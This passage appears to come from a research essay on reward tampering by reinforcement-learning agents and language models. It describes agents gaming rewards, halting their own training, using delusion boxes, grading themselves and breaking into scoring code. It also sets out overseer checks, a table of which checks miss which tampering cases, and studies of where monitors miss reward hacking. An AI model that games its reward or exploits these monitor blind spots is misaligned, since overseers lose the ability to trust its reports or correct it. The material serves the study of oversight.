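In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch raises the observed reward for each rock to 10. Learning from those rewards produced a policy that pushed rocks. The agent's existing reward model gave that policy a low score, so the program discarded the experiences. Across four grid worlds and three simulated-robot tasks, agents that screened experiences this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited flaws in the observed reward.

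The screen needs initial experience that is free of reward hacking. In one grid world, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough for every run to succeed, but without them the method did no better than an ordinary learner. In Tomato Watering, it worked only when the program simulated policies with a world model unaffected by the bucket. It also can't reject a flaw that the reward model already scores highly, such as a badly chosen bonus that was present from the start.

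### When the reward depends on learning

All these methods are harder to apply to curiosity. A curious agent's reward depends on its observations and on the state of its own model, and the agent has to change both to learn. On a diagram, the intended path runs from action to observation to model to reward. Removing that path would remove the agent's reason to explore, but the agent can also affect its reward through the model by stopping the model from training.

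In the one-pixel corridor, the agent's first prediction error is 0.25. Suppose the agent uses current-reward planning and is rewarded for prediction error. If it judges its plans with its present model held fixed, ten more visits seem to be worth 2.5, although the real total can never exceed one third. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, every plan seems worthless, because a fixed model never improves.

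It would be better to hold the learning procedure fixed and let the model change. Everitt and colleagues briefly suggest something similar for reward functions that learn from people. The agent would estimate what its model would learn from each plan if training ran as designed. A plan to halt the training and walk up and down the corridor would then be worth no more than one third. The agent would also gain nothing by erasing part of the model, because it would make the estimate as if it still remembered what it had erased.

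This removes the motive for tampering with training, but not the motive for the encryption device, since the agent really does learn each key with its training intact, or for feeding the camera an endless supply of new films. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs doesn't help, because an intrinsic reward already measures changes in belief. In the grid, beliefs about diamonds mattered because the designer wanted diamonds. Curiosity isn't aimed at any particular fact, so there is no specific belief for the reward program to check.

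Decoupled approval has a different problem, because an agent can't measure what it learned from an action it didn't take. It can use an ensemble to estimate the expected information gain of such an action, but the rating then comes from the agent's own models. If the agent damaged what those models had learned about one room, only the ratings for visiting that room would rise. The proof doesn't cover this kind of tampering. A person could rate exploratory actions instead, and decoupling would protect those ratings as before, but they would reflect the person's judgement rather than a measure of what the agent learned.

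Screening experiences might also go wrong with a curious agent, because its rewards are supposed to change as it learns. The program would have to use a reward model trained on earlier rewards to decide whether an unexpectedly large reward came from a discovery or from tampering. Opryshko and colleagues tested screening only with rewards for tasks, not for curiosity.

Africa and Ting argue that preventing wireheading requires designs in which agents can't control their reward signals. For a language model that grades itself, that could mean using a separate grader. A designer can put a curious agent's reward program and training code out of its reach, but the agent must still choose what it observes. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable.

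### Two checks on a curious agent

Even if a designer can't remove the motive for tampering, an overseer can check the reward afterwards.

One check is to recompute the reward from a protected copy. The overseer keeps the original reward program, the training code and saved versions of the agent's model where the agent can't alter them, along with a log taken directly from the sensors. To check a period of exploration, the overseer starts from the saved model, trains it on the logged observations in order and compares the resulting rewards with those the agent received. If an agent halted its training and then took a thousand steps in the corridor, it would have received a total reward of 250, while the replay would give at most 1/3.

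An overseer might extend REALab's comparison of written and observed values by replaying randomly chosen periods of training, since replaying everything would take about as much computation as training the model again. Small rounding differences between the replay and the original run would be normal.

The other check is to measure learning on held-out questions that the agent doesn't choose. The overseer tests the agent's model before and after a period of exploration on matters relevant to its job, such as which doors lead to a kitchen. The answers must come from a source the agent can't influence. The overseer also needs many questions. With a new set of 100 yes-or-no questions each time, a rise from 60% to 65% could easily be chance, because the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 2,500 questions per set, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

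Little or no improvement in the test score is a warning sign only when the intrinsic reward is high. The overseer should keep the test results out of the agent's reward, or training will reinforce whatever raises the score.

Nobody seems to have run both checks on the cases described so far, but the way each case works suggests the following results.

| Case | Replay from a protected copy | Held-out questions |
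|---|---|---|
| Watching a noisy television | Misses it, because the reward is correct | Catch it |
| Encryption device | Misses it | Catch it, unless the questions are about the keys |
| Halting the model's training | Catches it | Catch it |
| Reset button | Catches it if the replay works out the agent's needs from events in the world | Might show that the agent is learning little, but not why |
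| Delusion box that changes only the reward | Catches it | Miss it if the agent keeps exploring |
| Delusion box that hides the world | Catches it only if the log comes from outside the box | Catch it |
| Language model that grades itself | Misses it if the replay uses the model's own grades | Catch it if its answers don't improve |
| Agents in the July incident | Catches altered scoring code, but not the break-in | Miss it, because the agents learned a great deal |

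Metoyer's reset button shows why the log matters. If the replay reads the agent's needs after the button has set them to zero, it will reproduce the same reward. Calculating the needs from what the agent saw, picked up and opened will instead show that nothing had satisfied them.

Both checks would miss the break-in at Hugging Face and a robot that only reads its reward program. To catch either case, an overseer needs a record of what the agent accessed and what it had permission to access.

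### A correct replay of a wrong reward

A replay also repeats any mistakes in the reward program. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that such mistakes can be undetectable from the training record when an automatic checker rewards a language model's answers. Suppose the checker accepts an answer that could be right, or could be wrong in a way the checker doesn't test. The questions, answers, rewards and changes to the model are the same in both cases, so an alarm that uses only the training record must go off equally often in both. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate.

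Researchers tested this on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model got 95.2% right.

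The proof also applies to learning progress and information gain if the overseer calculates them from the training record alone. It doesn't apply to an overseer who can judge whether an answer is right, because that judgement adds information.

### How often monitors catch reward hacking

No published study seems to have used learning progress or information gain to monitor an agent for tampering. Researchers have instead tested monitors that use a model's answers, its written reasoning or its internal activity. Most of these tests concern reward hacking in general, so their error rates only roughly indicate how well the monitors would detect tampering.

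In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on three tasks with flawed rewards. Their monitors were a second language model acting as judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. When they simply penalised coding answers that a monitor flagged, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

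When writing biographies, the model could get more reward by inventing facts. The probe caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training. If one answer in ten were a hack and the probe wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers, then among 1,000 answers it would catch about 30 hacks, miss about 70 and raise 45 false alarms.

The share of hacks a monitor catches also depends on which model it is monitoring. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 2% of honest passes. On one set of programming tasks, a monitor that couldn't see the models' reasoning caught 86% of one model's hacks but 61% of hacks by models that had earlier been trained to have a particular character. An overseer who measured the catch rate only on the first model would have overestimated it for the others.

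Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always help detect reward hacking. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on flawed rewards hacked at least 59% of the time on coding and 93% on two other kinds of task. The study scored monitors with g-mean², the share of positive cases caught multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly passed. A coin toss would score 0.25, and the best result was 0.34. A stronger monitor raised the two versions of the score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, because the reasoning often contained little evidence of the hack.

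It is also hard to tell when hacking begins. To make the start detectable, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and tracked the score with and without it. They dated the start of hacking to the point where both the gap between the scores and the use of the shortcut had become large. In the six settings where hacking appeared, it began between step 68 and step 478. Biases that rewarded something already common in good answers tended to take effect sooner. The method works like the protected-copy check, but the researchers had a clean score to compare with only because they had added the bias themselves.

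Better monitoring can reduce hacking during training. Wong and colleagues used a stronger judge, flagged answers more readily and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. In the biography task, these changes lowered the hacking rate by about 86 percentage points compared with no monitor. Making similar changes to the probe, and dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them, lowered the rate by only 9 points.

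A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes gave the model no pattern to exploit. Random audits have a similar advantage, since a model can't predict which of its answers someone will check.
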